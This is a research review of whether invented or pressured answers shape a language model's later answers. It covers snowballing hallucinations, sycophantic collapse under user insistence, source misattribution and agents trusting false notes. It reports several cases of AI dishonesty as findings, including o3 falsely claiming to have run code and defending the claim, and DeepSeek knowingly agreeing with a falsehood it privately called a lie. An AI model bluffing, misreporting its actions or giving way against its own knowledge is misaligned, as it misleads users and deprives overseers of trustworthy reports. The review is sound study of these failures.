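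Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply the same idea to training. They treat the "Assistant" that answers users as a character whose traits the model infers from its training. They predict that training on an example will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that prompt. They use this to explain why models trained to write insecure code for ordinary requests sometimes also express a wish to harm people. By the same reasoning, training on invented answers could produce an Assistant that would rather bluff than admit ignorance.

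The same theory also gives a reason to expect less damage from forced answers. When the prompt asks for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues explain that code written on request is evidence that the model follows instructions, not that it is malicious.

A made-up calculation shows how much the request can matter. Suppose one speaker in ten is a bluffer. When asked something they cannot know, bluffers invent an answer 90% of the time and honest speakers do so 10% of the time. After one invented answer, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the speaker is a bluffer:

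(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

The probability has risen from 10% to 50%. If speakers can't decline, both kinds answer every time, and the probability stays at 10%. Their tone could still be revealing, because an honest speaker who had room to add "this is a guess" probably would have.

If a model learns mainly by inferring what the speaker is like, a hidden reward for guessing should do more damage than an explicit instruction to guess. An instruction such as "you must answer" is visible in the text and explains the guess, whereas a training reward usually isn't visible, so the example contains only an ordinary question and an unfounded answer.

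Experiments with fictional characters suggest that what a model learns from a text depends partly on who is speaking. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training models on stories in which one type of character mentions bees when told not to do something, while a rival type mentions crows. The Assistant picked up habits most strongly from characters who resembled it, such as helpful and polite ones. When a prompt gave it a sarcastic persona, sarcastic characters had more influence. An invented answer in the Assistant's own turn might therefore affect it more than a liar in a novel would, although bluffing is a very different habit from mentioning bees.

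There is less reason to expect one forced answer within a conversation to change the persona much, because the model has already been trained extensively in how the Assistant behaves. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) treats as open questions how reliably models stay in this character and whether drifting out of it explains some unusual behaviour. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their theory is. The theory makes carry-over plausible but gives no way to estimate how many bluffs would cause it.

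### Why human memory may be a poor guide

People come to believe details they invented partly because they forget where those details came from. Within a conversation, a model has the whole transcript available, including the note about the missing recording, the compulsory mood field and the answer "frustrated". An eight-week delay strengthened the effect in the prank experiment, but it would not change a saved transcript. A new session without saved notes contains no trace of the earlier answer.

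But a model can have the relevant text and still misidentify its source. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a source monitoring test for six open models. Each model completed word pairs, either by copying a second word that the user had supplied or by making one up, and then had to identify where the second word had come from. When asked immediately, the models recognised all of their own words.

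The results were very different when the test came after a block of ten or twenty pairs. Without feedback, the models correctly identified 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own, where guessing would give 50%. They strongly tended to attribute words to the user, and one model got all its own words wrong in 376 of 400 runs. People also tend to mistake words they imagined for words they were shown. Telling the models whether each judgment was right only evened out the two scores, at about 57%, and their confidence did not predict which judgments were correct.

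The misattribution that Ranjan and colleagues found cannot be forgetting in the human sense, because nothing had faded from the models' context. It could still do similar damage, since a model that attributes its own invention to the user has a reason to trust it. The experiment has clear limits as evidence for forced confabulation, because it used word pairs, which are neither true nor false. The models were also not especially powerful, so a current leading model might do much better.

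A model may also have no belief to change. When it lacks the knowledge to answer a question, it often gives incompatible answers in separate attempts. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* takes this as a sign that the model has no stable belief about the answer. A model that answers "June" in one conversation and "March" in the next has no lasting picture of either, unlike a child who invents a green hat and may picture it and remember the picture a week later.

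### What each route would require

To show a human-like effect within a conversation, a model would have to treat its forced answer as evidence about the caller, even though the context shows that it had no transcript. Repeating "frustrated" would not be enough, because the model might still be following the original instruction to answer. The behavior would be closer to the human effect if the model were free to decline but answered that the transcript showed a frustrated caller. The word-pair results make this mistake plausible, at least in weaker models.

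Saved notes are closer to human forgetting, because a summary can keep an invented detail such as "caller frustrated" and leave out that nobody transcribed the call. The model in the next session sees the invention without the information that would expose it. The invention survives only if the model also trusts the note over any better evidence. Dixit and colleagues found that agents did this with false notes about their tasks. They called it "confabulation", a term they took partly from Chrobak and Zaragoza's work.

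They tried to fix this by having a program extract the failed actions from the log, so that the agent no longer had to work out what had gone wrong. Notes naming the correct object rose from 0 of 121 to 134 of 156. Even so, the agent solved only three of the sixteen stuck tasks, so false notes were probably not the main obstacle in most of them. It is also unclear whether it mattered that the agent wrote the notes itself. If someone else's false note would mislead the agent just as much, then forcing the agent to invent one does harm only by putting misinformation in the notes.

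For the effect to be in the weights, training would have to change the model's answers in conversations without pressure. Supervised fine-tuning could do this directly. If the training data repeatedly give June as a stranger's birth month, the model may come to give that false answer consistently, where before its guesses varied.

Right-or-wrong rewards are less likely to teach a model a particular falsehood, because a wrong guess earns no reward. They do reward lucky guesses, which reinforces the habit of answering when unsure. For this habit to become broader dishonesty, training would also have to change how the model presents the information it has learned, perhaps by changing what it infers about the Assistant's character.

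### Rival predictions

A test can distinguish these possibilities only after the pressure has ended and the model is free to decline again. The table compares a pressed model with a control that received the same questions without pressure. A model could show more than one pattern. Asking again only about the answer it made up under pressure would not reliably distinguish a greater readiness to guess from a changed belief.

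| Prediction | The question it was forced to answer | Other questions | Internal signals of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry-over | Declines as often as the control | Same as the control | Same as the control |
| Lower threshold for answering | Guesses more often, but admits guessing if asked | Guesses more often when unsure | Same as the control |
| Changed belief | Repeats the invention with confidence and may cite evidence that never existed | Same as the control, unless the answer depends on the invention | Weaker for the invention, otherwise unchanged |
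| General shift towards dishonesty | Defends the invention as fact | States more falsehoods with confidence, even where it knows the answer | Still present, but at odds with what the model says |

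## Experiments that fix a model's first answer and measure the next ones

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) call it "snowballing" when a model states a wrong answer and then defends it with false claims that it rejects when asked about them separately. They tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. For example, GPT-4 denied that 10733 is prime and explained that it equals 3 × 3577, which is actually 10731. In a new session, it correctly replied that 10733 is not divisible by 3.

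ChatGPT and GPT-4 began more than 95% of their replies with "Yes" or "No". Working out whether a number is prime takes more steps than a model can do while computing a single token, so this first word was often wrong. It stayed in the context, and the explanation that followed had to fit it. ChatGPT answered 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 17%. Zhang and colleagues then asked each model, in new sessions, about the false claims in its explanations. ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false claims as false, and GPT-4 identified 87%.

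Nobody pressed the models to answer in this experiment, and they could have said they were unsure, but they tended to give a verdict before reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning first, the models got every senator question right, along with at least 90% of the prime-number questions and 70% of the flight questions. The early verdict therefore probably caused many of the errors. Some snowballing remained even when the models reasoned first. When GPT-4 still reached a wrong answer, it had nearly always relied on a claim that it could reject when asked about it separately.

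The separate check was easier than the original task, because it pointed the model to the one claim that was wrong. The right answer to most of the checks was also "No", which would raise the score of a model that tends to say "No". That tendency cannot explain the whole result, since the models had wrongly said "Yes" about the senators and the flights. Even so, the new session shows that GPT-4 could still test for divisibility but had failed to do so while defending an answer.

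### Formats that demand an early answer

If answering early leads to errors, requiring an early answer should make errors more common. In a small test of this, reported in *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, that the user wanted to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. The user has to drive, because the car needs to be there. Over 210 runs with various instructions, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and made no recommendation in the other six.

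Some of the instructions required the STAR format, whose headings are situation, task, action and result. The model then has to put a recommendation under "Action" before it has finished its answer. Jo suggests that this slot locks the model into its choice, because one set of instructions with the format produced the wrong answer every time. A comparison of the four sets of instructions that assigned the model a role gives this little support:

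| Runs that recommended walking | Free format | STAR format |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 36 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| With a note that the car is in the user's driveway | 37 of 40 | 37 of 40 |

The difference in the first row could easily be chance, and the second row has no difference. The model was also wrong so often in the free format that the STAR format could hardly have raised its error rate.

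Reasoning before the answer barely helped here. Jo's first results suggested it helped a good deal, but many of those runs hit a length limit before reaching an answer. With a higher limit, the model still recommended walking in 85% to 100% of runs under each set of instructions. Jo also found signs in the model's internal activity that it leaned towards walking before it had written a recommendation, even in five of six runs that ended with driving. So the "Action" slot may only have recorded a preference the model already had.

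The experiment tested one model on one question, and the model had all the information it needed. It therefore provides little evidence about formats like Usman's compulsory mood field, where the correct answer was that nobody could know.

### Replacing the first wrong fact

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested snowballing by changing the first error in an answer and observing the later ones. They asked three models 200 obscure questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. They kept 111 answers in which a model had stated a wrong fact and built at least one further claim on it. They cut each answer off at the wrong fact, inserted a different fact, and had the model continue.

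When the researchers inserted the correct fact, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, and the average number of later errors per answer fell from 1.70 to 0.75, although the continuations were about as long as before. Later errors fell in all three models (GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and ALLaM-2-7B).

The model made later errors about as often after a different wrong fact as after the correct one. In the 97 cases where it agreed to continue from both, 45% of the continuations from the correct fact had a later error, compared with 39% of those from the wrong fact, a difference well within chance (p = 0.38).

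Sadi and colleagues found evidence against the idea that the models knew the right answer but their own opening words committed them to a wrong one. If that were so, the correct fact should stop the later errors and another falsehood should bring them back, but the models should also answer correctly when they start afresh. When asked each question again with no earlier answer in the conversation, they got only 2 of the 111 right. The correct fact had removed every later error in 50 cases, and the model knew that fact in just one of them. Nearly all of these answers must therefore have begun with a gap in knowledge, because a model cannot suppress knowledge it does not have.

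But the result is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' findings, because the two studies checked different claims. Zhang and colleagues asked about the later claims, such as whether 3 divides 10733. Sadi and colleagues asked the original question again, and a model that gets an obscure fact wrong will usually get it wrong again. The models might still have rejected some of the later claims if asked about them separately. Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that obscure questions are the least favourable setting for the idea and recommend a follow-up with questions the models can answer.

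The fall from 92.5% to 48.1% may also be due in large part to how they chose the answers. Suppose a model adds a false detail to half of its answers on obscure subjects, whatever the first fact is. If researchers keep only the answers with a false detail, the error rate starts at 100%. Almost any change to the opening then makes the model write a new continuation, and the rate drops to about half. This would resemble the reported fall even though the first error had no influence on the later ones. Sadi and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that some of the later errors were made up independently of the first. Having the models continue from the same wrong fact, slightly reworded, would help to settle this.

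The comparison between the correct fact and the new wrong fact does not have this problem, because both continuations were new. It gives no sign that models make more errors after starting from a falsehood than from the truth, and with 97 cases, the correct fact is unlikely to have a benefit of much more than five percentage points. The models refused to continue 12 times after a wrong fact and 5 times after the correct one. They may sometimes have noticed the falsehood, but this difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.065).

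### Writing "Yes" or "No" into the model's turn

The chess experiment in *Written Once, Read Differently* measures an earlier answer's influence more cleanly. It writes a "Yes" or "No" into the model's turn, then asks a related question. Armstrong, the paper's author, ran it on 22 open models, with six questions about each of 120 subjects, including sports, foods, animals and professions. In the main version, Armstrong instructed the models to answer as a random adult taking an opinion survey, using only "Yes" or "No".

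The experiment measures the second answer in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "Yes" divided by the probability of "No":

ℓ = log [P(Yes) / P(No)]

A value of zero means that both answers are equally likely. The coupling between two questions is the difference that the first answer makes to the second:

κ = ℓ(second question, after "Yes") − ℓ(second question, after "No")

For example, suppose the first question is whether chess is a sport and the second is whether it is physically demanding. If the model's probability of saying "Yes" to the second is 60% after a first "Yes" and 30% after a first "No", the log-odds are 0.41 and −0.85, and the coupling is the difference, 1.26. A positive coupling means the model is more likely to say "Yes" to the second question after a first "Yes" than after a first "No".

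The first answer changed the probability of a second "Yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the 22 models, and by an average of 71 points in the other, the very small Qwen3-0.6B.

The coupling was often negative, meaning a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" less likely. This is sometimes sensible, since someone who calls chess a sport has less reason to call it mainly a hobby. But every model received the same questions, and the share of pairs with a positive coupling still varied greatly from model to model.

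| Model | Pairs with a positive coupling |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, before instruction tuning | 93% |
| Mistral-7B, after instruction tuning | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, as a survey respondent | 12% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, as a helpful assistant | 81% |

Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions, reduced the share of positive couplings in all three models that Armstrong could compare before and after. The last two rows are more striking because only the instructions at the start of the conversation changed. A tendency to agree with earlier answers therefore can't explain all of these results, and we can't predict the direction of the effect from the questions alone.

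Armstrong also looked for the cause inside the models. A model's internal state at each token is a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Armstrong subtracted the state at an inserted "No" from the state at an inserted "Yes", which gives a direction in that space, and averaged over many questions to find one shared direction for each model. The next step was to remove the information along this direction from the model's states:

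new state = h − (h·g − m)g

Here h is the original state, g is the shared direction with a length of 1, h·g is how far the state lies along g, and m is the typical value of h·g in ordinary text. The formula replaces h·g with m and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. After Armstrong applied it across a range of layers, at most 17% of the coupling remained in any model. Removing a random direction instead left at least 75%.

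The influence of an earlier answer therefore seems to depend on one general signal, whether the subject is chess or politicians. A false memory, by contrast, concerns a particular thing that someone believes they saw. The signal also has some effect on ordinary answers. Even when a gentler version of the removal left the first token of the text untouched, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B changed more than a third of their answers to questions asked on their own. Most of the other models kept at least 90% of theirs.

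The experiment isolates the effect of one word very well, but it can't show whether a forced answer makes later answers worse. Both conversations contain a forced answer, so neither is an unpressured control, and many of the questions have no correct answer. The model could not decline the second question either.

An inserted "Yes" also differs from a guess made under pressure because no visible demand explains it, so it might influence later answers more. It might instead influence them less if models treat text they generated differently from text someone else wrote for them.

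### Whether the answer has to be the model's own

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested whether it matters who a model thinks gave the earlier answer. They had eight models answer 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. They then presented each dilemma again with a position that the model had not preferred, and described this position as the previous answer of the model itself, of the user or of another AI. They counted the position as adopted if the model now gave it a higher probability than its original favourite. The effect was very large in three of the models:

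| Model | "Your previous answer" | The user's answer | Another AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% |

The other five models, which include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, adopted an answer presented as their own earlier one in only 12% to 42% of cases. They still adopted it more often than the same answer from another AI. Wang and Koch describe these five as the newer models, but one of them, Phi-4, is older than DeepSeek-V3.2, so age cannot fully explain the difference. In GPT-4o, leaving the word "your" out of the sentence cut the rate from 81% to 13% on a smaller set of dilemmas.

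Wang and Koch then added an argument for the model's original view. It overturned more than half of the adopted positions in seven of the eight models, all except Qwen-2.5, so their description of these positions as "remarkably durable" seems too strong. They also repeated the false statement about the earlier answer alongside the argument, so the experiment does not measure how well the adopted positions last without that statement.

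None of these models had given the answer in question. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025) used answers that the models had given, and compared models that could see the initial answer before deciding again with models that could not. It reports that a model was more likely to stick with its own answer if it could see it. When the researchers said that the answer came from another model of similar size, seeing it made no reliable difference. The model changed its mind 33.2% of the time with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden.

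At least some models therefore seem to give extra weight to answers they wrote themselves. In the 2009 crime-video experiment by Pezdek and colleagues, people were less likely to repeat details they had made up than details an interviewer had suggested. If models favour their own answers, forced inventions could be a bigger problem for them than the human research suggests. But moral dilemmas have no correct answer, and sticking to an earlier choice is not the same as believing an invented fact.

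### Runs of errors in long answers

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied errors that models made without any inserted text. Models from the Qwen3 family wrote long factual answers, and Claude, with access to web search, judged whether each claim had support. Chakrabarti then calculated how much an unsupported claim raises the risk that the next claim will be unsupported too:

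relative risk = P(next claim unsupported | this claim unsupported) / P(next claim unsupported | this claim supported)

The relative risk rose steadily with model size, from 1.08 to 1.71. The last row of this table follows from the other two.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk after a supported claim | 74% | 29% |
| Relative risk | 1.08 | 1.71 |
| Risk after an unsupported claim | about 80% | about 50% |

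The smaller model makes so many errors that its relative risk could not exceed 1.35, which exaggerates the contrast with the larger model. But the difference between the two risks also grows, from about 6 percentage points in the smaller model to 21 in the larger one, so the increase with size is probably real.

Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable applies only to how quickly they get worse within an answer. On one set of questions, the share of unsupported claims rose from 11% at the start of an answer to roughly 28% at the end for Qwen3-32B, and from 63% to roughly 72% for Qwen3-0.6B. The bigger model got worse faster but was far more accurate throughout.

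Errors can also occur together without causing each other. A biography might move from a well-known career to an obscure childhood, where the model knows very little and gets several claims wrong in a row. Chakrabarti repeated the analysis using only answers with both supported and unsupported claims, and the relative risk stayed above 1. This addresses differences in difficulty between topics, but not between passages in the same answer.

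Chakrabarti also intervened after the first error, using a stronger model as an "oracle". For each possible next token x, the disagreement between the two models is

δ(x) = log p_model(x) − log p_oracle(x)

At points of strong disagreement, Chakrabarti changed the model's probabilities to reduce the variance of δ while keeping its average the same. This makes the model less likely to choose tokens on which the disagreement is unusually large or small. At the best setting for each model, the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%.

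Later errors can therefore be avoided even when the first one stays in the text. The intervention does not show that the first error caused them, because the stronger model's judgments may have led the weaker one to make better claims. Chakrabarti treats the result as an upper limit on what a practical method could achieve, since a model in ordinary use has no stronger model to judge its claims.

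The findings on uncertainty are more relevant to calibration. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Entropy is high when many tokens seem plausible and low when one stands out. It jumped at the start of the first unsupported claim, but half of that increase disappeared within one token. Chakrabarti also used semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning across repeated attempts. It was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first ones in a run. There were almost four times as many of these follow-on claims as first ones, so a detector that relies on the model's uncertainty would give its weakest warnings for most of the errors.

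Once an answer has named a university that someone supposedly attended, only a few next sentences are plausible, so repeated attempts will tend to agree. This is a more ordinary explanation for the result than a loss of self-knowledge. The model might be as unsure as ever if asked in a new conversation where the person had studied. Chakrabarti measured the model's uncertainty while it continued from its own invention. Probes of its internal activity could test whether it still holds information about the truth.

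### False notes carried into later attempts

Dixit and colleagues studied a household agent that came closer to real pressure, because it had to explain its failures with hardly any evidence. It had to write at least one explanatory note in 50 of 134 tasks. In 16 of those 50, at least half of the notes after the first were near-copies of earlier ones. In these 16 stuck tasks, none of the 121 notes named the right object.

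Dixit and colleagues found that repetitive notes were associated with slow progress, with a correlation of 0.81 between repetition and the number of attempts. But a hard task could cause both, because an agent that keeps failing in the same way has little new to write. The rerun without notes addresses this, but it led to success on only two of the tasks.

Even those two are doubtful evidence that the notes did harm. Dixit and colleagues report that without notes the agent solved each of them in one trial. If that means the first attempt, deleting the notes can't have made the difference, because an agent has no notes on its first attempt. The improvement might be due to chance or to a change in the model between the original runs and the new ones. The original results are also puzzling, because Dixit and colleagues say the 16 tasks took an average of 7.6 trials to solve but count none of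 them as solved.

The newer gpt-4o-mini always named the right object in its notes but still solved only two tasks, the same two that gpt-3.5-turbo solved without notes. Its notes also caused a new kind of failure, in which the model copied their planning style into its actions. In one task, it sent the simulator pieces of a plan instead of commands for nine trials in a row.

Better feedback may make an agent less likely to invent reasons for its failures. In a set of programming problems, the agent could see which test its code had failed, and its notes became repetitive in 4 of 23 cases, compared with 16 of 50 in the household tasks. The two sets of tasks are too different for a firm conclusion. A more direct test would be to let the household agent write "I don't know why this failed" and compare its later attempts with those of an agent that has to give a reason.

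Another experiment by Sadi and colleagues bears on whether it mattered that the agent wrote the notes itself. They hid a false statement, such as Sydney being the capital of Australia, among about 30 lines of unrelated true ones. Pythia-2.8B, a small model without instruction tuning, repeated the falsehood more than 95% of the time, and usually did so even when it had answered correctly without the text. The prompt told it to answer only from the text, so it was partly following instructions. An agent that treats its notes as instructions might similarly follow false notes, whoever wrote them.

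### Asking again after the damage

Measuring carry-over requires removing the first answer and testing the model again, but few of these experiments do so. The results from those that do are encouraging. GPT-4 could reject most of its false claims in a new session, and Llama 3.2 3B recovered most of its correct answers when Dutta and colleagues deleted the conversation in which a user had persuaded it to abandon them.

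Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-Snowball*, instead tried reminding models to look closely at the image again. They asked eleven models six questions about each image. The third question had a false premise about the image, such as by asking what a nonexistent object was doing, and the next two built on it. The reminder came in the sixth.

| Accuracy | First question | Fifth question | Sixth question |
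|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 11% | 74% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60% | 9% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 49% | 78% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65% | 65% | 76% |

All eleven models did better on the sixth question than on the fifth. Most also did better on the sixth than on the first, which suggests that the sixth question was easier, so the size of the recovery is hard to judge. Because the false premise came from the user, the drop in the middle may reflect deference rather than attachment to an earlier answer. But the false conversation was still in the context when the models recovered, so a model that has gone along with a falsehood for several turns can often abandon it when told to check the evidence. That instruction may not help a model that has invented a caller's mood, because it has no recording to check.

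## Experiments in which the user insists

Researchers who study sycophancy usually ask a model a question and then have a user dispute the answer. The mildest challenge is "Are you sure?", which adds no information. In other designs the user repeats a wrong answer, asks about something that does not exist, or shows the model a document with a planted error. Most of these experiments end once the model gives in, so only a few can measure how the pressure affects later answers.

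In an influential early test from 2023, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used single follow-up messages such as "Are you sure?". *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) extended this approach to longer conversations.

A bare challenge still makes some small open models change their answers. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that it changed 38.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to screened questions, about as many as when the user stated a wrong opinion (32.8%). The figure was 10.7% for Mistral-7B and only 0.8% for Gemma-2-9B. But changing an answer can also improve it. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), challenged models correct themselves more than they give in, provided they have room to finish reasoning.

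### How often current models give way

In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models with their reasoning switched off. The user first asked a question neutrally, then pushed a particular answer in three further messages. By the end, the models had adopted the user's answer in 1.3% of conversations about plain facts and 29.7% of conversations about logic puzzles where refuting the user's answer took several clues. When the user wanted approval for a personal choice, the models gave it 77% of the time.

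On the hard puzzles, models gave way mostly when they could not reliably solve the puzzle. They gave way in 35.5% of those conversations, compared with 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve. Yang and colleagues then tested Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna with maximum reasoning. Both solved nearly all of these puzzles, and neither gave way on any.

Models resisted much less well when the user kept finding new arguments. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had one model play a mistaken user for up to 25 turns, starting from a question with a false premise. They counted a collapse only when the other model asserted the falsehood as its own claim.

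| Share of 100 questions lost | By turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% |

These figures include two to eight questions per model on which the model never stated the correct position. Claude Sonnet 5 was the judge, and a person who checked a sample of its verdicts on these questions agreed with 86% of them, so small differences between models mean little.

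The improvised arguments seem to explain much of the gap between the two studies. When Tang and colleagues replaced them with a fixed script, DeepSeek's collapse rate by turn 5 fell from 50% to 20%. They also found that models weakened most often after emotional appeals, whereas emotional framing had no added effect in Yang's experiment. The simulated user in SPINE chose its own tactics and may have used emotional appeals when the model had already begun to weaken. Yang and colleagues set the framing in advance, so their result is better evidence of whether emotional appeals cause models to weaken.

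### Pushing a model that has declined to answer

Most sycophancy experiments start from a correct answer, but two recent studies come closer to testing forced confabulation. Some of Yang's questions asked for a quantity that nobody has measured, and the user then insisted on an exact value. The models asserted an exact value in 8% of conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5-397B never did, while Gemini 3 Flash did in 35.6%.

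In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models medical questions with the correct option removed, so the right reply was "None of the above". The user then suggested the wrong options one at a time. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the share of correct abstentions was 32.4 percentage points lower than when the models saw all the options at once. The drop was 16.4 points when the models were defending a correct diagnosis. GPT-5.2 lost 2.3 points defending a diagnosis on published clinical cases and 29.5 points defending an abstention.

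Guo and colleagues also found that models abandoned "None of the above" for a wrong suggestion about as readily as for a right one, so the suggestions produced answers but revealed little knowledge. However, "None of the above" is a firmer claim than "I don't know", and a model that had admitted ignorance would have had more reason to consider a suggestion. The scoring also treated a model's first switch as final, so it can't show whether any model would have returned to its original answer.

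### Invented scenes in films and novels

In *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would accept falsehoods they had written themselves. They asked five models for two true statements and two lies about each of 1,000 popular films and 1,000 novels. Each model then judged the statements without being told which were true. Finally, a user told the model that the scenes described in the two lies were their favourites.

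DeepSeek had made up a scene for *The Shawshank Redemption* in which a prisoner called Red tries to escape in a laundry truck. When the user claimed to love this scene, DeepSeek praised the choice and explained why the scene was so powerful.

In a separate test on the same films, the user asked about "the scene with the Hitler reference" and then asked again. The last column of the table gives the share of films for which the model had confirmed such a scene by the second request.

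| Films | Judged its own statements correctly | Accepted its own lies | Confirmed a Hitler reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 91.7% | 64.6% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 58.7% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5 | 98.9% | 13.3% | 67.9% |
| Grok 4 | 97.1% | 11.2% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 93.4% | Very few | 9.2% |

Ignorance explains little of the acceptance shown in the third column, since the models had labelled most of the accepted lies as false in the separate check. The results for novels were similar. But there was no independent answer key, so an accepted "lie" may occasionally have been true.

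GPT-5 rejected most of its own lies but often accepted the Hitler scene, although Dutta, Datta and colleagues estimate that only 11.6% of the films contain a reference to him. This is probably because a false plot point contradicts the story, while ruling out a passing mention requires knowing every line. That explanation would fit Yang's finding that models yield more when a claim is harder to check.

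### Claiming to have known a falsehood already

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports the nearest parallel in models to misjudging the source of a memory. Eight models answered 200 factual questions after reading a document that contradicted the correct answer. Jeripity Venkata then searched the 2,263 answers that agreed with the document for phrases such as "I know" or "from my training" near the false claim.

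Llama 4 Maverick appeared to claim independent knowledge of the falsehood in 15.2% of its answers, and the other models in 3.6% to 6.2%. A manual check suggested that about 40% of the flagged passages were false alarms, which reduces Llama's rate to roughly 9%, or 33 of 363 answers. In one of these answers, the document placed The Hague in Douglas County, and Llama wrote that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska, although no such village exists.

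The model had the document in front of it but presented the claim as something it had confirmed itself. In the word-pair test by Ranjan and colleagues, models tended to make the opposite mistake and credit their own words to the user. But the models in Jeripity Venkata's study were explaining an answer, and nobody asked them where they had learned it. Claiming to know it may have been a way to make the explanation persuasive rather than a mistake about where the information came from.

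The falsehood also came from the document, so the misinformation effect is the closer human comparison. About two-thirds of the answers came from prompts that told the models to use only the document, so the rates may not apply when models can weigh the document against what they learned in training.

### Defending an invention

A model can also fail by sticking to a false claim. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for running any, and tended to defend these claims when users questioned them. In one conversation it said it had run the code on a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer.

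Sycophancy cannot easily explain this, because confessing would have been the easiest way to please a sceptical user. Transluce suggested that it happened partly because o3 had no access to its reasoning from earlier turns. When a user asked how it had reached an answer, it could either say that it couldn't tell or make something up. If so, o3 lacked the kind of information that people lose when they forget where a memory came from.

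Later models seem to invent answers less often. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a test that asked models about images it had removed. o3 gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. This doesn't establish how GPT-5 behaves when someone challenges an answer it has already invented.

One of the researchers behind the film audit writes in Stuff that models may stick to a falsehood even when a user challenges it with facts. The audit doesn't support this, because its user proposed falsehoods and never corrected them.

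### Giving way in words and changing confidence

A model may agree with a user while still representing the user's claim as wrong. Tang and colleagues looked for this in the written reasoning that some models produce before a reply. When the models gave in, the correct fact was still present in 83% of the reasoning traces they could examine from Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and in 50% of those from Claude Sonnet 5. In one case, DeepSeek gave in to a user who insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. Its reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out.

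In such cases the model has become dishonest without losing its knowledge. The other half of Claude's collapses are harder to interpret, because a model may not write down everything it represents. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) also finds that models often mix their corrections with affirmative phrases and hedges, so a reply may sound like agreement when it isn't.

In *AssertBench*, Lee and Chowdhary (2025) gave seven models 2,000 true statements, each from a user who claimed to know that it was correct or, in another version, incorrect. The models had to agree or disagree and state their confidence from 0 to 100. Every model was worst calibrated when the user called the statement incorrect. Between each model's best and worst conditions, calibration error rose by about 68 percentage points for o3-mini and about 15 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

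This could happen without any change in confidence. Suppose a model always reports 90% confidence, and is right 95% of the time when the user is right but 40% of the time when the user is wrong. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy grows from 5 points to 50 because the model stays just as confident when it accepts the user's wrong answer. Each question in this test was also a separate conversation, so the result concerns calibration under pressure, not afterward.

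### After the user withdraws the claim

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether the effects of pressure last within a conversation. A user argued more and more insistently for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question over several turns, then took it back. Shnaidman tested seven open models on 500 questions from each of two benchmarks: TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and the harder MMLU-Pro.

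The measure is the extra probability that the model still gives to the wrong answer *w*:

Δ = p(w after the withdrawal) − p(w without any pressure)

For example, Qwen2.5-14B assigned the wrong answers on MMLU-Pro an average probability of 8% without pressure and 96% under pressure. After the user asked it to ignore the earlier messages, the probability fell to 36%, so Δ, the increase that remained, was about 27 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, the probability rose from 8% to 93%, then fell to 11%. Across all fourteen model-benchmark pairs, the average Δ was 30 points.

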